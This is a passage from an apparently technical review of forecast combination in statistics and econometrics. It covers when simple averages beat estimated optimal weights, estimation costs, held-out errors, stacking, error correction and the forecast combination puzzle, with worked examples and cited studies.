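| Standard deviation of shock | Loss against known weights | Loss against estimated weights | Samples in which a test rejects equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 26.2% | 100% |
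| 2 | 11.6% | 7.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 1.9% | 56% |
| 4 | 3.3% | −0.4% | 36% |
| 7 | 1.1% | −2.5% | 18% |

Estimating the weights raises the MSE by about 3.7% at every size of shock. Once the shock's standard deviation reaches 4, the optimal weights would lower the MSE by less than that, so the simple average does better. Yet a test at the 5% level rejects equal weights in 36% of those samples. A rejection is therefore good evidence that the optimal weights are unequal, but not that estimating them will lower the MSE.

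Elliott also looked for this pattern in seven US macroeconomic series, using longer horizons as a stand-in for larger shocks and combining forecasts from three simple models. Between one and four quarters ahead, the average's relative loss fell from 14.1% to 2.6% for unemployment and from −0.2% to −12.7% for GDP. Most of the series moved in the predicted direction, but only one of the 21 differences between the two methods was significant at the 5% level. The relative loss against known weights is never below zero, so the large negative figures also need another explanation, such as estimation error or weights that drift over time. In the published version, *Forecast combination when outcomes are difficult to predict* (2017), Elliott writes that the relative loss "can be small", where the draft had said that it is, and the 26% in the first row of the simulation justifies the weaker wording.

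An input that every model omits acts like such a shock if it is unrelated to the models' own errors, although someone might still identify the input and add it to the models.

### Models that use different parts of the same data

Forecasters with access to the same data often choose different variables from it. Hendry and Clements analyse an outcome that depends on two inputs, x and z, and is forecast by two models, one using only x and the other only z. If the inputs are uncorrelated, each model's error is the shock to the outcome plus the effect of the missing input. The simple average then beats the better model whenever the effect missing from the better model has more than a third of the variance of the effect missing from the other.

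Correlated inputs can make the gain from averaging much larger. In one simulation, x and z have a correlation of 0.75 and both raise the outcome. The MSE is 0.60 for the model with x, 1.14 for the model with z, and 0.27 for the simple average of their forecasts. A model with both inputs could get close to 0.16, the variance of the shock.

The average does so well because the models' errors have a correlation of about −0.4. Each model's only coefficient is too large because it picks up part of the missing input's effect. When x is unusually high relative to z, the first model forecasts too high and the second too low. If the correlation between the inputs is −0.75 instead, the coefficients are too small, the error correlation is 0.79, and the average has an MSE of 0.76, which is worse than the better model's 0.60. Highly correlated inputs therefore do not necessarily produce highly correlated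 errors, which is a reason to check the errors directly.

### Shifts in the mean

Hendry and Clements suspect that sudden shifts in the mean of a series explain more of the success of combining than stable misspecification does. In another of their simulations, the inputs again have a correlation of 0.75, and the mean of z jumps by one standard deviation just as the forecasters make their forecasts. Forecasts from the model without z do not reflect the jump and are too low by 1.00 on average. Those from the model with z are too high by 1.12, because its coefficient on z is too large. The two models have MSEs of 1.64 and 2.52, while the average of their forecasts has an MSE of 0.31. Unlike the offsetting biases in the gas, electricity and water example, these biases did not exist before the jump, so the forecasters could not have corrected them beforehand.

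Reversing the sign of the correlation again removes the gain. Both models then forecast too low, and the average has an MSE of 1.94, higher than the better model's 1.64.

If the shift is in the outcome's own equation, all the forecasts usually miss together at first, but the models may recover at different speeds. An equilibrium-correction model, which pulls forecasts back towards a long-run relationship estimated on old data, can keep missing in the same direction for many periods. A cruder model of period-to-period changes adapts sooner. The equilibrium-correction model might well have encompassed the cruder one before the shift, so a forecaster who drops encompassed models would have discarded the one that later does best. Estimated weights have a similar weakness because they favour whichever model a shift has not yet affected.

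This is a reasonable argument for keeping some weight on a model that looks redundant, but only if shifts happen often enough to keep changing the models' ranking. A single model that adapts quickly may do better than a combination. In the gas, electricity and water data, differencing the exponential-trend model lowers its sum of squared errors to 59.0, compared with 78.8 for the combination of the original forecasts.

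### Noisy coefficients in nested models

So far the better model's coefficients have been free of estimation noise. Clark and McCracken (2006), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, study the case where they are estimated with noise. The larger of their nested models is correctly specified, but its extra inputs have only weak effects. In a short sample, the noise in the extra coefficients can reduce accuracy as much as the extra inputs improve it.

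Take one extra input x, with mean zero, variance V and a true coefficient b. The small model ignores x. The large model adds b̂x to the forecast, where b̂ is an unbiased estimate of b with variance v. Putting a weight of λ on the large model means adding λb̂x, and the MSE that this contributes on top of the shock is

V·[(1 − λ)²·b² + λ²·v]

The first term is the error from shrinking the coefficient, and the second is the error from the noise. The sum is smallest at λ = b²/(b² + v), which leaves the small model a weight of 1/(1 + b²/v). Clark and McCracken estimate b²/v from the data. With one extra input, their estimate is the square of the coefficient's t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error). A t-statistic of 1 gives the two models equal weights, and a t-statistic of 2 gives the small model a weight of 0.2.

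Mixing the two forecasts therefore shrinks uncertain coefficients towards zero. The gain is consistent with the proof because the large model's forecast is no longer the conditional expectation. The estimation error b̂ − b enters both that forecast and the gap between the two forecasts, so the large model's error is correlated with the gap.

The gains are modest. In simulations based on US inflation, with an initial 80 quarters of data and two models of about equal accuracy, the simple average of their forecasts lowered the MSE by about 0.5% when the large model had one extra input and by about 2.5% when it had five. When the five extra inputs had no effect, the large model's MSE was 5–8% above the small model's, while the average's was only about 1.5% above it.

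Clark and McCracken then compared forecasting methods on 12 US economic and financial series over two periods, giving 24 cases. The simple average's MSE was on average 2.5% above that of the best method in each case, compared with 4.3% for a combination with estimated weights, 6.9% for the large model and 8.4% for the small one. For GDP growth from 1992 to 2004, the large model's MSE was more than 6% above the small model's, yet averaging the two gave an MSE 2.8% below the small model's. Bayesian estimation of the large model, which pulls its coefficients towards zero directly, gave an MSE on average 3.0% above the best method's, so much of the benefit of combining is available from one carefully estimated model.

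The usual regression on past errors estimates the combining weight poorly when the models are nested. Clark and McCracken show that the estimate remains random even in very large samples.

The same trade-off arises when one dataset covers many similar series. A forecaster can fit a separate model to each series, which is noisy, or one model to all of them, which ignores real differences. In *Forecasting with panel data*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026) combined the two kinds of forecast for house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas and for 187 categories of consumer prices. The combinations beat the separate models in over 90% of the areas and in 73–97% of the price categories, depending on the combination. These results don't show whether the combinations beat the better of the two forecasts in each case, but they were almost never the least accurate method.

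Averaging can improve even a single model's forecasts. Lee describes bagging, which refits a model to many random resamples of its data and averages the forecasts.

### Pooling the inputs or pooling the forecasts

A forecaster who has both models' inputs can put them all into one model instead of combining the two forecasts. Engle, Granger and Kraft argued for this in 1984, and the information-set proof supports them, since no combination of the forecasts can beat the conditional expectation given all the inputs. A weighted average also loses information. When x and z are uncorrelated, averaging the forecasts from the x model and the z model halves the response to each input, whereas a joint model can respond fully to both.

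Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, make the case for the other side. Their best argument is the cost of estimation. Even a correctly specified joint model has more coefficients to estimate, and the noise in them can outweigh the information lost by averaging. Suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1, the same coefficient θ and a correlation of r with each other. For equal weights, their approximate condition for the average of the two single-input forecasts to beat the joint model simplifies to

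σ²/T > θ²(1 − r)(1 − r²)/(3 − r)

where σ² is the variance of the shock and T is the number of observations. With θ = 0.5 and T = 100, the average wins if σ is above 2.9 when the inputs are uncorrelated, and above 0.9 when r is 0.8. At those thresholds the inputs explain about 6% and 52% of the variance of the outcome. With strongly correlated inputs, then, the average can win even when the outcome is fairly predictable.

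However, in Huang and Lee's simulations with 100 observations, the average's MSE is at best about 1.6% below the joint model's, but it is almost three times the joint model's when the inputs are uncorrelated and there is very little noise.

Huang and Lee also argue that if the joint model omits a relevant third input, combining forecasts can beat it even in very large samples. That cannot be right in their set-up, where the relationships are stable and linear and the inputs are normally distributed. With enough data, the joint model's forecast converges to the conditional expectation given its two inputs, and the combination uses only those inputs. In their simulations with 1,000 observations, the simple average's remaining advantage is under 0.2%, about what the noise in two coefficients would produce. A lasting advantage requires the relationships to change over time. Hendry and Clements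 expect pooled inputs to do better when the shifts occur in the inputs, but not when the equation for the outcome changes.

Stock returns suit pooled forecasts because so little of their variation is predictable. Huang and Lee forecast the US equity premium, the return on shares above the risk-free rate, from 12 predictors, using data from 1927 to 2003. For one-month-ahead forecasts starting in 1969, the average of 12 single-predictor forecasts had an MSE 1.8% below that of the historical mean, while a regression on all 12 predictors had an MSE 1.0% above it. For forecasts starting in 1980, the figures were 0.6% below and 5.9% above. Averaging the 12 forecasts is equivalent to using one equation with each single-predictor slope divided by 12, so it is again a form of shrinkage. *Does a lot help a lot?*, another study of US stock returns, also finds that methods that pool information fit past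 data very well but have highly volatile errors on new data.

The joint model is better when data are plentiful and the inputs have clear, stable effects. When the predictors are weak and the record is short, averaging small models is safer, although shrinking the joint model's coefficients is a serious alternative. Sometimes a joint model can't be built because the forecasts come from a survey and only the respondents know the inputs.

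### Checks to make before computing a weight

A good first step is to list each model's inputs, including the date of the data, any transformations and the fitting period. If model 1 includes all of model 2's inputs, a positive weight on model 2 needs a specific explanation, such as noisy coefficients, a different functional form or a faster response to shifts. If each model has inputs that the other lacks, a joint model is worth trying first.

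The next step is to compare the errors before, during and after any known break. If the errors offset each other only around one break, the past gain may not recur. If the less accurate model became the more accurate one after the break, a weight estimated mainly on the earlier period could favour the model that is now worse.

The gap between the forecasts also limits the gain, and this limit can be calculated before any outcomes are known. If M1 and M2 are the MSEs of the better and worse models, w is the weight on the worse model, and G is the mean squared difference between their forecasts, the combination's MSE is (1 − w)·M1 + w·M2 − w(1 − w)·G. Since M2 is at least M1 and w(1 − w) is at most one quarter, no convex combination can lower the better model's MSE by more than G/4. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.6 and the better model's RMSE is about 3, combining can lower its MSE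 of about 9 by at most 0.09, or 1%.

If the limit allows a useful gain, the next step is to plot model 1's errors against the gap. The slope of the best-fitting line through the origin is the optimal weight on model 2, and the plot shows how many points support that weight. In the airline data, leaving out July alone moves the slope from 0.47 to 0.72.

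## Estimating the weights from past errors

The optimal weight depends on the two models' MSEs and the average product of their errors. The true values are unknown, so forecasters estimate them with averages over past errors. The arithmetic is easy, and the usual mistake is to use the wrong errors.

### The procedure

1. Put the two models' errors side by side, with one row per target date and a separate table for each horizon (how far ahead the forecasts look). Drop dates for which either forecast is missing, and measure both errors against the same version of the outcome, since statistical offices revise their figures.
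2. Average each column to check for bias. If a model has clearly been too high or too low, correct each of its forecasts using only errors already known at the time.
3. Compute the averages of e1², e2² and e1·e2, which are M1, M2 and C. If both columns average zero, these are the two variances and the covariance.
4. Compute w = (M1 − C)/(M1 + M2 − 2C).
5. Freeze w, apply it to later forecasts, and compare the result with each model alone and with the simple average over the same dates.

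The forecast horizon also limits which errors a forecaster can use. The loss from a forecast made several periods ahead can be observed only after those periods have passed (*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, 2026). Someone who forecasts a year ahead every quarter doesn't yet know the errors of the last few forecasts, so a backtest that uses those errors before they would have been known overstates what the method could have achieved.

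Step 5 matters a great deal in the airline data. Suppose a forecaster had estimated the weight on exponential smoothing from the errors for January to June 1953 and used it for the rest of the year. In those six months, exponential smoothing had an MSE of 164, against 289 for Box-Jenkins, and the formula gives it a weight of 1.26. The next table gives the MSEs for July to December.

| Forecast | MSE, July to December |
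|---|---|
| Box-Jenkins alone | 86 |
| Simple average | 94 |
| Exponential smoothing alone | 228 |
| Combination with w = 1.26 | 349 |

The 20% gain over the whole year came from a weight chosen in hindsight. Six errors are far too few to estimate a weight, but the example shows how much the score can differ when the weight is chosen without hindsight.

### The same calculation as a regression

As noted earlier, the optimal weight is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin in a plot of model 1's errors against the gap between the forecasts. That gap equals e1 − e2, so the line is a least-squares regression without an intercept:

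e1 = w·(e1 − e2) + u

Here u is the combined error. Any statistics package will therefore compute the weight.

Adding an intercept corrects the combination for bias at the same time. Over the full year of airline data, the weight on exponential smoothing moves from 0.47 to 0.53, and the intercept lowers every combined forecast by 3.5. The MSE is 137.9, the same as when the biases were removed first.

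In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan proposed regressing the outcome itself on the forecasts. They compared the usual regression, in which the weights sum to one, with two others that do not restrict their sum. The table also includes the intermediate form just described.

| Constant | Weights | What the regression assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No | Sum to one | Neither forecast is biased |
| Yes | Sum to one | Any bias stays the same |
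| No | Free | The outcome is a fixed multiple of some mix of the forecasts |
| Yes | Free | The outcome has a stable linear relationship with the forecasts |

Free weights can correct mistakes that a weighted average cannot. In the shop example, when both models added 0.5A instead of A, the optimal weight on model 2 was zero and the MSE stayed at 13. Given enough data, a regression with free weights and a constant would put a weight of 1 on each forecast and set the constant to −100. The combined forecast would then be 100 + A + B, which has an MSE of 9.

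The drawback of the free regression is that the combination no longer follows the level of the series automatically. Suppose the weights sum to 0.97 and the constant is 3. If both models correctly forecast 100, so does the combination. If the series rises to 150 and both models follow it, the combination forecasts 148.5. Wang and colleagues report a warning from a later review that users of the free regression need to consider whether the series is stationary, the errors are serially correlated and the forecasts are nearly collinear. Forecasts from models built on the same data are usually nearly collinear.

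Granger and Ramanathan found that the regression with a constant and free weights did best on forecasts of quarterly hog prices, within and outside the fitting sample. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied that restrictions can still improve predictions, and found small gains from them in forecasts of US gross national product. Wang and colleagues describe comparisons in which requiring nonnegative weights did at least as well as the simple average and better than the other regressions. Weights that sum to one are the safer choice for two similar models and a few dozen errors, but the free regression is worth trying on a long record of a series that doesn't drift.

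### Which errors to use

Errors on the data used to fit the models are the most convenient to use, but they make flexible models look too accurate. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) describes the classical theory of this effect, which Bradley Efron called optimism. The gap between the expected training error and the error on new outcomes depends on the covariance between each observation and its own fitted value. A model that follows every observation closely has a large covariance, and so a large gap.

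For a correctly specified linear regression with p coefficients, n observations and a shock variance of σ², the expected training MSE is σ²(1 − p/n), and the expected MSE on new outcomes at the same inputs is σ²(1 + p/n). With 100 observations and σ² = 1, a model with 5 coefficients has an expected MSE of 0.95 in training and 1.05 on new outcomes, while a model with 40 has 0.60 and 1.40. The gap between training and test error, called optimism, can also grow during training. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) found, in an experiment on a dataset of 442 observations, that a neural network's optimism rose substantially as training went on, while a linear model's stayed near zero.

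Training errors also understate the correlation between the two models' errors. A flexible model partly fits the shocks in its training data, so those shocks shrink in its errors but remain in the other model's. In new data, both models' errors include the full shock. The invented example below uses a flexible model and a simple one.

| Errors | RMSE, flexible | RMSE, simple | ρ | Optimal weight on flexible |
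|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Held-out | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | −0.14 |

The training errors put a weight of 0.97 on the flexible model. On the held-out errors, the flexible model is less accurate than the simple one, and its error ratio of 1.10 exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.075, so no convex combination beats the simple model alone. Using the training weight gives a held-out MSE of about 1.20, 20% above the simple model's. Even equal weights do better, with an MSE of 1.06. The same problem arises, and is harder to detect, with language models that have seen the answers in their training text.

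Rolling-origin errors avoid this. The forecaster fits both models to the data up to some date, forecasts the next few periods, moves the date forward and repeats. Every error then comes from a model fitted only to earlier data, whereas ordinary cross-validation with random folds can fit a model to data from after the period it predicts. Five rounds require fitting each model five times, which takes little time for a regression but can take too long for a large neural network. The earlier rounds also use less data than the final models will have, so they can understate the accuracy of a model that needs a lot of data.

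If refitting is impossible, the forecaster can estimate the weight from errors in the first part of a test period and keep the rest for scoring. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) divides its forecasts this way. In one version, it estimates the weights from the first 54 months, starting in January 1996, and uses the next 78 to decide how strongly to shrink them, which leaves only the forecasts after 2006 for the final test. Splitting the test period uses up data quickly. With 40 quarterly forecasts, an even split leaves 20 errors for estimating the weight and 20 for scoring.

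Held-out errors do not always give better weights than training errors. *REATS* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026), a study of combining time-series models, estimated fixed nonnegative weights from each kind of error on eight datasets, with seven times as much training data as validation data. For small models, the weights from training errors gave an average test MSE of 0.135, against 0.152 for the weights from validation errors. About four-fifths of that difference comes from a single dataset of exchange rates. For large pretrained models, the two sets of weights gave almost the same MSE, 0.161 and 0.160. A short validation period can be unrepresentative, which can do more harm than moderate overfitting. The remedy is to collect more held-out errors, for example by rolling the origin further back.

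### Keeping the weight and the score apart

The fitted weight minimises the MSE over the errors used to estimate it, so the combination can't do worse than either model on those errors, since weights of 0 and 1 were both available. A gain measured on them is therefore no evidence that combining works. Even if the true optimal weight on model 2 is zero, fitting a weight to T errors that are unrelated over time lowers their MSE by about 1/T on average, or 5% with 20 errors. That is twice the largest true saving from a convex combination of two models with an error correlation of 0.95.

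The same applies to any other choice based on scores, such as the window length, the amount of shrinkage or the list of models. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, took unusual care over this when they combined forecasts for patients in intensive care. During development, they fitted weights on half of the validation patients and scored them on the other half. They then fixed the method, refitted the weights on all the validation patients and scored the result once on the test patients. When they later added a stronger model, they reported that comparison separately because they had already seen the test results.

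Their development runs also show how much the measured gain can depend on a single split. In the smallest of the five hospital databases, the gain over the best single model ranged from 1% to 11% depending on which half of the patients they used for fitting. A forecaster with patient records can repeat the random split and see how much the gain varies. With one time series, the closest equivalent is to move the cut-off date and check whether the conclusion still holds.

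### How far back to look

Bates and Granger doubted that one weight would stay right over time. Their original proposals, as Wang and colleagues describe them, include using only the most recent errors, giving older errors exponentially less influence, and averaging the newly estimated weight with the previous one. If exponential discounting counts each error d times as much as the one after it, a long record carries about as much information as (1 + d)/(1 − d) equally weighted errors, which is 39 at d = 0.95 and 19 at d = 0.90.

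A short window lets the weight adapt quickly to changes but makes it noisier, so if nothing has changed, discarding old errors only makes the estimate worse. A short window can also fall entirely within a quiet period, a concern that *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) raises about the 60- and 120-month windows common in finance. The paper adds that the Bank of England discounted the evidence of the 1970s and 1980s by estimating its models on 30 years of low inflation.

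After a structural break, it helps to estimate the weights from only recent observations. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) simulates a break and re-estimates the weights on the latest 20 or 40 observations. Two of the weighting methods then perform better than the simple average, even though the window lengths were chosen casually. In simulations with known break dates, *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) finds that allowing for the breaks significantly reduces the combined forecast's MSE. These gains are probably an upper limit, because forecasters rarely know the date of a break until well afterwards.

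A sensible way to start is to estimate the weight from all the held-out errors, then again from each half. In the airline data, the weight on exponential smoothing is 1.26 in the first half of the year and 0.22 in the second. Six errors in each half are too few to tell a real change from noise, and in that situation the simple average is hard to improve on.

### Stacking

Stacking is the machine-learning term for learning a combining rule from forecasts on data that the models did not see in training. The rule may be a weighted average or a more complex model, such as a decision tree that takes the forecasts as inputs. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) finds that stacking can perform poorly on relatively small datasets, even with regularisation to restrain the weights.

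*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test for time series. It compares 33 ways of combining forecasts from 11 models on 50 datasets containing about 90,000 series, using errors from five rolling validation windows. The next table shows point-forecast errors relative to the median of the 11 forecasts, measured by a scaled absolute error instead of the MSE.

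| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best model on validation data | 1.026 |
| Weights based on each model's own accuracy | 0.989 |
| Learned linear weights | 0.975 |
| Learned nonlinear combination | 1.033 |
| Several stackers, combined by a further stacker | 0.954 |

Learned linear weights reduced the error by 2.5%, while the nonlinear rules overfitted. The comparison somewhat favours the linear methods, because Bosch and colleagues show only the method in each category that ranked best on the test data, and they had 18 linear methods to choose from but only two simple averages. The two-stage stacker does not benefit from this selection. It trains its final stage on the last validation window, which the first-stage stackers have not yet used, and so applies the rule about separate data twice. It typically takes about seven minutes to fit, compared with five seconds for the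 linear weights.

Fracarolli and Riezler combined 14 models whose errors had average correlations between 0.82 and 0.87. They used separate weights for each of up to 94 clinical variables and lowered the MSE by 6–11% relative to the best single model. If all 14 models were equally accurate, those correlations would allow a reduction of about 12–17%, so the result is plausible.

Nonnegative weights that summed to one, and were pulled towards a ranking rule where data were scarce, reduced forecast error by an average of 8.7% across the five databases. Regression weights that could be negative reduced it by 4.9%, and in one database they did worse than the best single model. The ranking rule alone, which gave the best five models weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, reduced error by 7.2%, so most of the gain required only a ranking of the models for each variable.

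Both studies estimate weights from much more data than a typical economic forecaster has. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) bounds the error added by fitting a few convex weights on independent held-out samples and concludes that with a thousand samples the fitting is "statistically almost free". The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so it is about three times as large with 60 samples. Sixty quarterly errors also carry less information than 60 independent samples if each error resembles the one before.

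### Errors that persist from one period to the next

Forecast errors are often serially correlated, so if one forecast was too low, the next is likely to be too low as well. One cause is a model that adapts slowly. Another is overlap between the periods being forecast. If someone forecasts two quarters ahead every quarter, consecutive errors share one quarter's shock. For a series whose level moves by independent shocks of equal variance, this overlap alone gives consecutive errors a correlation of 0.5, even if the forecaster uses all the available information.

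Serial correlation does not in general bias the estimated weight, but it makes the estimate less precise than the number of errors suggests. It may also leave something to correct. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) add half of the last combined error to the next combined forecast, which is the correction that lowered the MSE from 150 to 103 in the airline data. Suppose the combined errors average zero and have a stable MSE of V and a correlation of r with the previous error. Adding γ times the last error to the forecast gives

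MSE after correction = V·(1 + γ² − 2γr)

The best γ is r, which reduces the MSE by a fraction r². With γ = 0.5 the MSE is V·(1.25 − r), so adding half the last error helps only if r is above 0.25. In the airline data r is about 0.54, and the formula predicts a 29% reduction, close to the actual 31%.

The correction also changes the best weight. To estimate the weight for a corrected combination, the forecaster subtracts γ times the previous error from each error and applies the usual formula to the remainders. With γ = 0.5 and the errors from February to December, the weight on exponential smoothing rises from 0.47 to 0.82, because its errors are more persistent and the correction removes more of them. The corrected MSE is 94 with that weight and 112 with equal weights, but the weight was again chosen in hindsight. Liu and Vasnev estimate the weights and γ jointly by generalised least squares,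 a form of regression that allows for correlated errors.

They then applied the correction to average one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the US SPF, from 1969 (1981 for consumer prices) to mid-2025. The table gives the RMSE after adding half of a past error, relative to that of the uncorrected average. The last three columns leave out 2020–2022.

| Series | Preceding error, all quarters | Preceding error | Estimate of preceding error | Last published error |
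|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

Outside the pandemic years, the correction lowers the RMSE by about 15% for three of the four series. But a forecaster could not have made it in time, because the preceding error is still unknown when the survey's respondents forecast next quarter. The statistical office has not yet published the current quarter's figure. Liu and Vasnev tried replacing the missing outcome with the respondents' own estimate for the current quarter, but this helped only for unemployment. Using the last available error made the forecasts worse for all four series.

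Overlap would produce nearly the same pattern. A forecast for next quarter made without this quarter's figure extends two quarters beyond the last published data. For a series whose level moves by independent shocks, the formula then gives a relative RMSE of 0.87 using the preceding error and 1.12 using the one before it. The first three series come close to both numbers. Much of the persistence in these errors may therefore be impossible to exploit in real time. Consumer prices from 2022 to mid-2025 are an exception, since using even the last published error lowered the RMSE by 11%, but that period contains only 14 quarters.

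The gain also shrinks at longer horizons. Four quarters ahead, even the best fixed fraction for each series, chosen in hindsight, lowers the RMSE by only 1–3% outside the pandemic years. A large one-off error can make the next forecast worse, because the correction carries half of it forward, as happened with unemployment in 2020. The correction can also do harm if the errors become less persistent. In a simulation by Liu and Vasnev where persistence falls sharply halfway through, adding half the last error raises the MSE by 11% after the change, and adding a fraction estimated from past errors raises it by 21%.

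Before trying the correction, a forecaster should compute the correlation between each combined forecast's error and the latest error known when that forecast was made. If the correlation is below 0.25, adding half the latest error will make the forecasts worse.

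## When the gain is smaller than the cost of estimating the weights

Error in the estimated weight adds to the MSE of the combined forecast. When two models are similar, this increase is often larger than the reduction the optimal weight would bring. The combination then has a higher MSE than a simple average, or even than the better model alone.

### What an estimated weight costs

Because the estimated weight is a regression slope, the standard formula for the variance of a slope applies to it. Let Mc be the MSE of the combination at the optimal weight, G the average squared gap between the forecasts and T the number of past errors. If the models are unbiased and their errors are unrelated from one period to the next, the formula gives

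variance of the estimated w ≈ Mc / (T·G)

This variance grows without bound as the two forecasts converge, because G approaches zero and Mc does not. Its square root is the standard error of the weight, roughly how far a typical estimate lies from the true value.

A weight that is off by d raises the MSE by d²·G. The average of d² is the variance above, so

expected cost ≈ [Mc / (T·G)]·G = Mc / T

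G cancels, so estimating one weight from 40 errors raises the combined MSE by about 2.5%, whether the forecasts are nearly identical or very different. But the gain from combining shrinks as the forecasts converge, as the next table shows for two equally accurate models. The last column gives the number of past errors needed for a combination with an estimated weight to match model 1 alone.

| ρ | Standard error of w with 40 errors | Largest convex saving | Past errors needed to match model 1 |
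|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 2.5% | 39 |
| 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.5% | 199 |

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) derives the same penalty by treating the weight as random from the start. If the weight is independent of the new forecasts, the variance of the combination rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap. If it is not independent, the combination can also be biased, even though neither original forecast is. A simple average avoids both problems because its weights are constants.

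Combining m forecasts requires estimating m − 1 weights, which raises the combined MSE by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T, where T is the number of past errors. Elliott and Liao call this the best case for estimated weights. For normally distributed errors, regression theory gives (m − 1)/(T − m), which is noticeably larger in short samples. With four forecasts and 20 past errors, the increase is 19% instead of 15%.

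### How many past errors it takes to break even

Using the optimal weight w instead of model 1 alone lowers the MSE by w²·G. Estimating the weight adds Mc/T to the MSE, which is G times the variance of the estimate. The estimated weight therefore gives a lower MSE than model 1 alone only if the true w is more than one standard error from zero, and a lower MSE than the simple average only if the true w is more than one standard error from one half.

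If s is the share of model 1's MSE that the optimal weight saves, combining with an estimated weight matches model 1's expected MSE when T = (1 − s)/s. In the earlier case of ρ = 0.95 and k = 1.02, the optimal weight is 0.30 and saves about 0.9%. A forecaster then needs roughly 105 past errors, or 26 years of quarterly forecasts, to match model 1. With 40 errors, the combination's expected MSE is 1.5% higher than model 1's.

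The simple average is even harder to beat here. It saves 0.5% without any estimation, so the optimal weight can add only another 0.4%. An estimated weight beats the simple average only with about 250 past errors, which is more than 60 years of quarterly data.

In practice the true weight is unknown, and the square of its estimate exceeds the square of the true weight, on average, by the estimate's variance. Correcting for this raises the threshold from one standard error to about 1.4, the square root of two. An estimated weight closer to zero than that gives little reason to expect combining to improve on model 1.

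In the airline data, the weight of 0.47 has a standard error of about 0.28. It is 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is some evidence for combining the two forecasts, but only 0.1 standard errors from one half, the weight in a simple average. Estimating the weight from twelve errors adds an estimated 12.5 to the MSE, while the optimal weight lowers the simple average's MSE by only 0.1, so there is no evidence for estimating the weight.

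Persistent errors raise the break-even point further. If the combined error and the gap each have a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive values, and values further apart are unrelated, the variance of the estimated weight is about 50% larger. The break-even point in the worked case then rises from 105 errors to almost 160.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Simple averages have repeatedly beaten combinations with estimated optimal weights in practice. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* credits Stock and Watson with naming this finding in 2004. Clemen had already concluded in 1989 that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Consensus Economics, which sells combined forecasts, appears to use simple averages.

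In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined quarterly forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) from 1971 to 1982. The forecasts came from four large econometric models, run by Wharton, Chase, Data Resources (DRI) and the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis. For each forecast they estimated the weights from the previous 20 errors, and they scored every method on the same later quarters. The table shows the MSEs for nominal GNP growth.

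| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 18.2 | 47.9 |
| Weights from the full covariance matrix | 25.3 | 76.5 |
| The same, kept within the range of the forecasts | 22.1 | 69.6 |
| Weights that ignore correlations | 18.4 | 50.9 |
| Regression with a constant and free weights | 30.7 | 45.0 |
| Best single model, chosen in hindsight | 18.9 (Wharton) | 44.7 (DRI) |

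One quarter ahead, the covariance weights did 39% worse than the simple average. Across both real and nominal GNP and all four horizons, replacing them with the simple average lowered the MSE by 17.6% on average. That is close to the 16% reduction expected if the true optimal weights were no better than equal ones and estimating them raised the MSE by the theoretical 19%. Estimation error alone could therefore account for most of the result, but with only about 25 scored quarters, chance could also have had a large effect.

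The error correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, and some of the estimated weights were extreme. In one case, weights estimated from only five errors ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The four models forecast growth of 3.3% to 8.5%, but the combined forecast was −9.0%, compared with actual growth of 6.8%.

The simple average did less well against the best single model. It beat all four models one quarter ahead for both nominal and real GNP, but DRI beat it at all three longer horizons for both series. A forecaster could not easily have used DRI's advantage, because DRI was the least accurate of the four for real GNP one quarter ahead. A single past error was no guide to which model to use. For nominal GNP one quarter ahead, relying on the model with the smallest error last time gave an MSE of 21.2, while relying on the one with the largest gave 19.5.

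### Why estimated weights lose

Estimation error is the usual explanation for why equal weights often forecast better than estimated ones. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, support it with simulations and a second look at an empirical study by Stock and Watson. Wallis (2011), in *Combining forecasts – forty years later*, argues that equal weights are biased away from the optimum, but when the forecasts are similarly accurate, the squared bias is smaller than the variance of an estimated weight. Kang (1986), in *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts*, had already found that estimated weights were unstable, both in simulations and in forecasts of nominal GNP.

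Estimation error cannot be the whole explanation, since a large enough gain would outweigh it. Elliott and Liao therefore ask how much the optimal weights could gain in realistic conditions. They used all 6,648 triplets of forecasters in the US SPF who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. The optimal weights always beat the simple average in sample, by construction. Out of sample, the simple average did better in about half of the triplets. This result is weaker than the usual statement of the puzzle, and the triplets are far from independent because they share forecasters and quarters.

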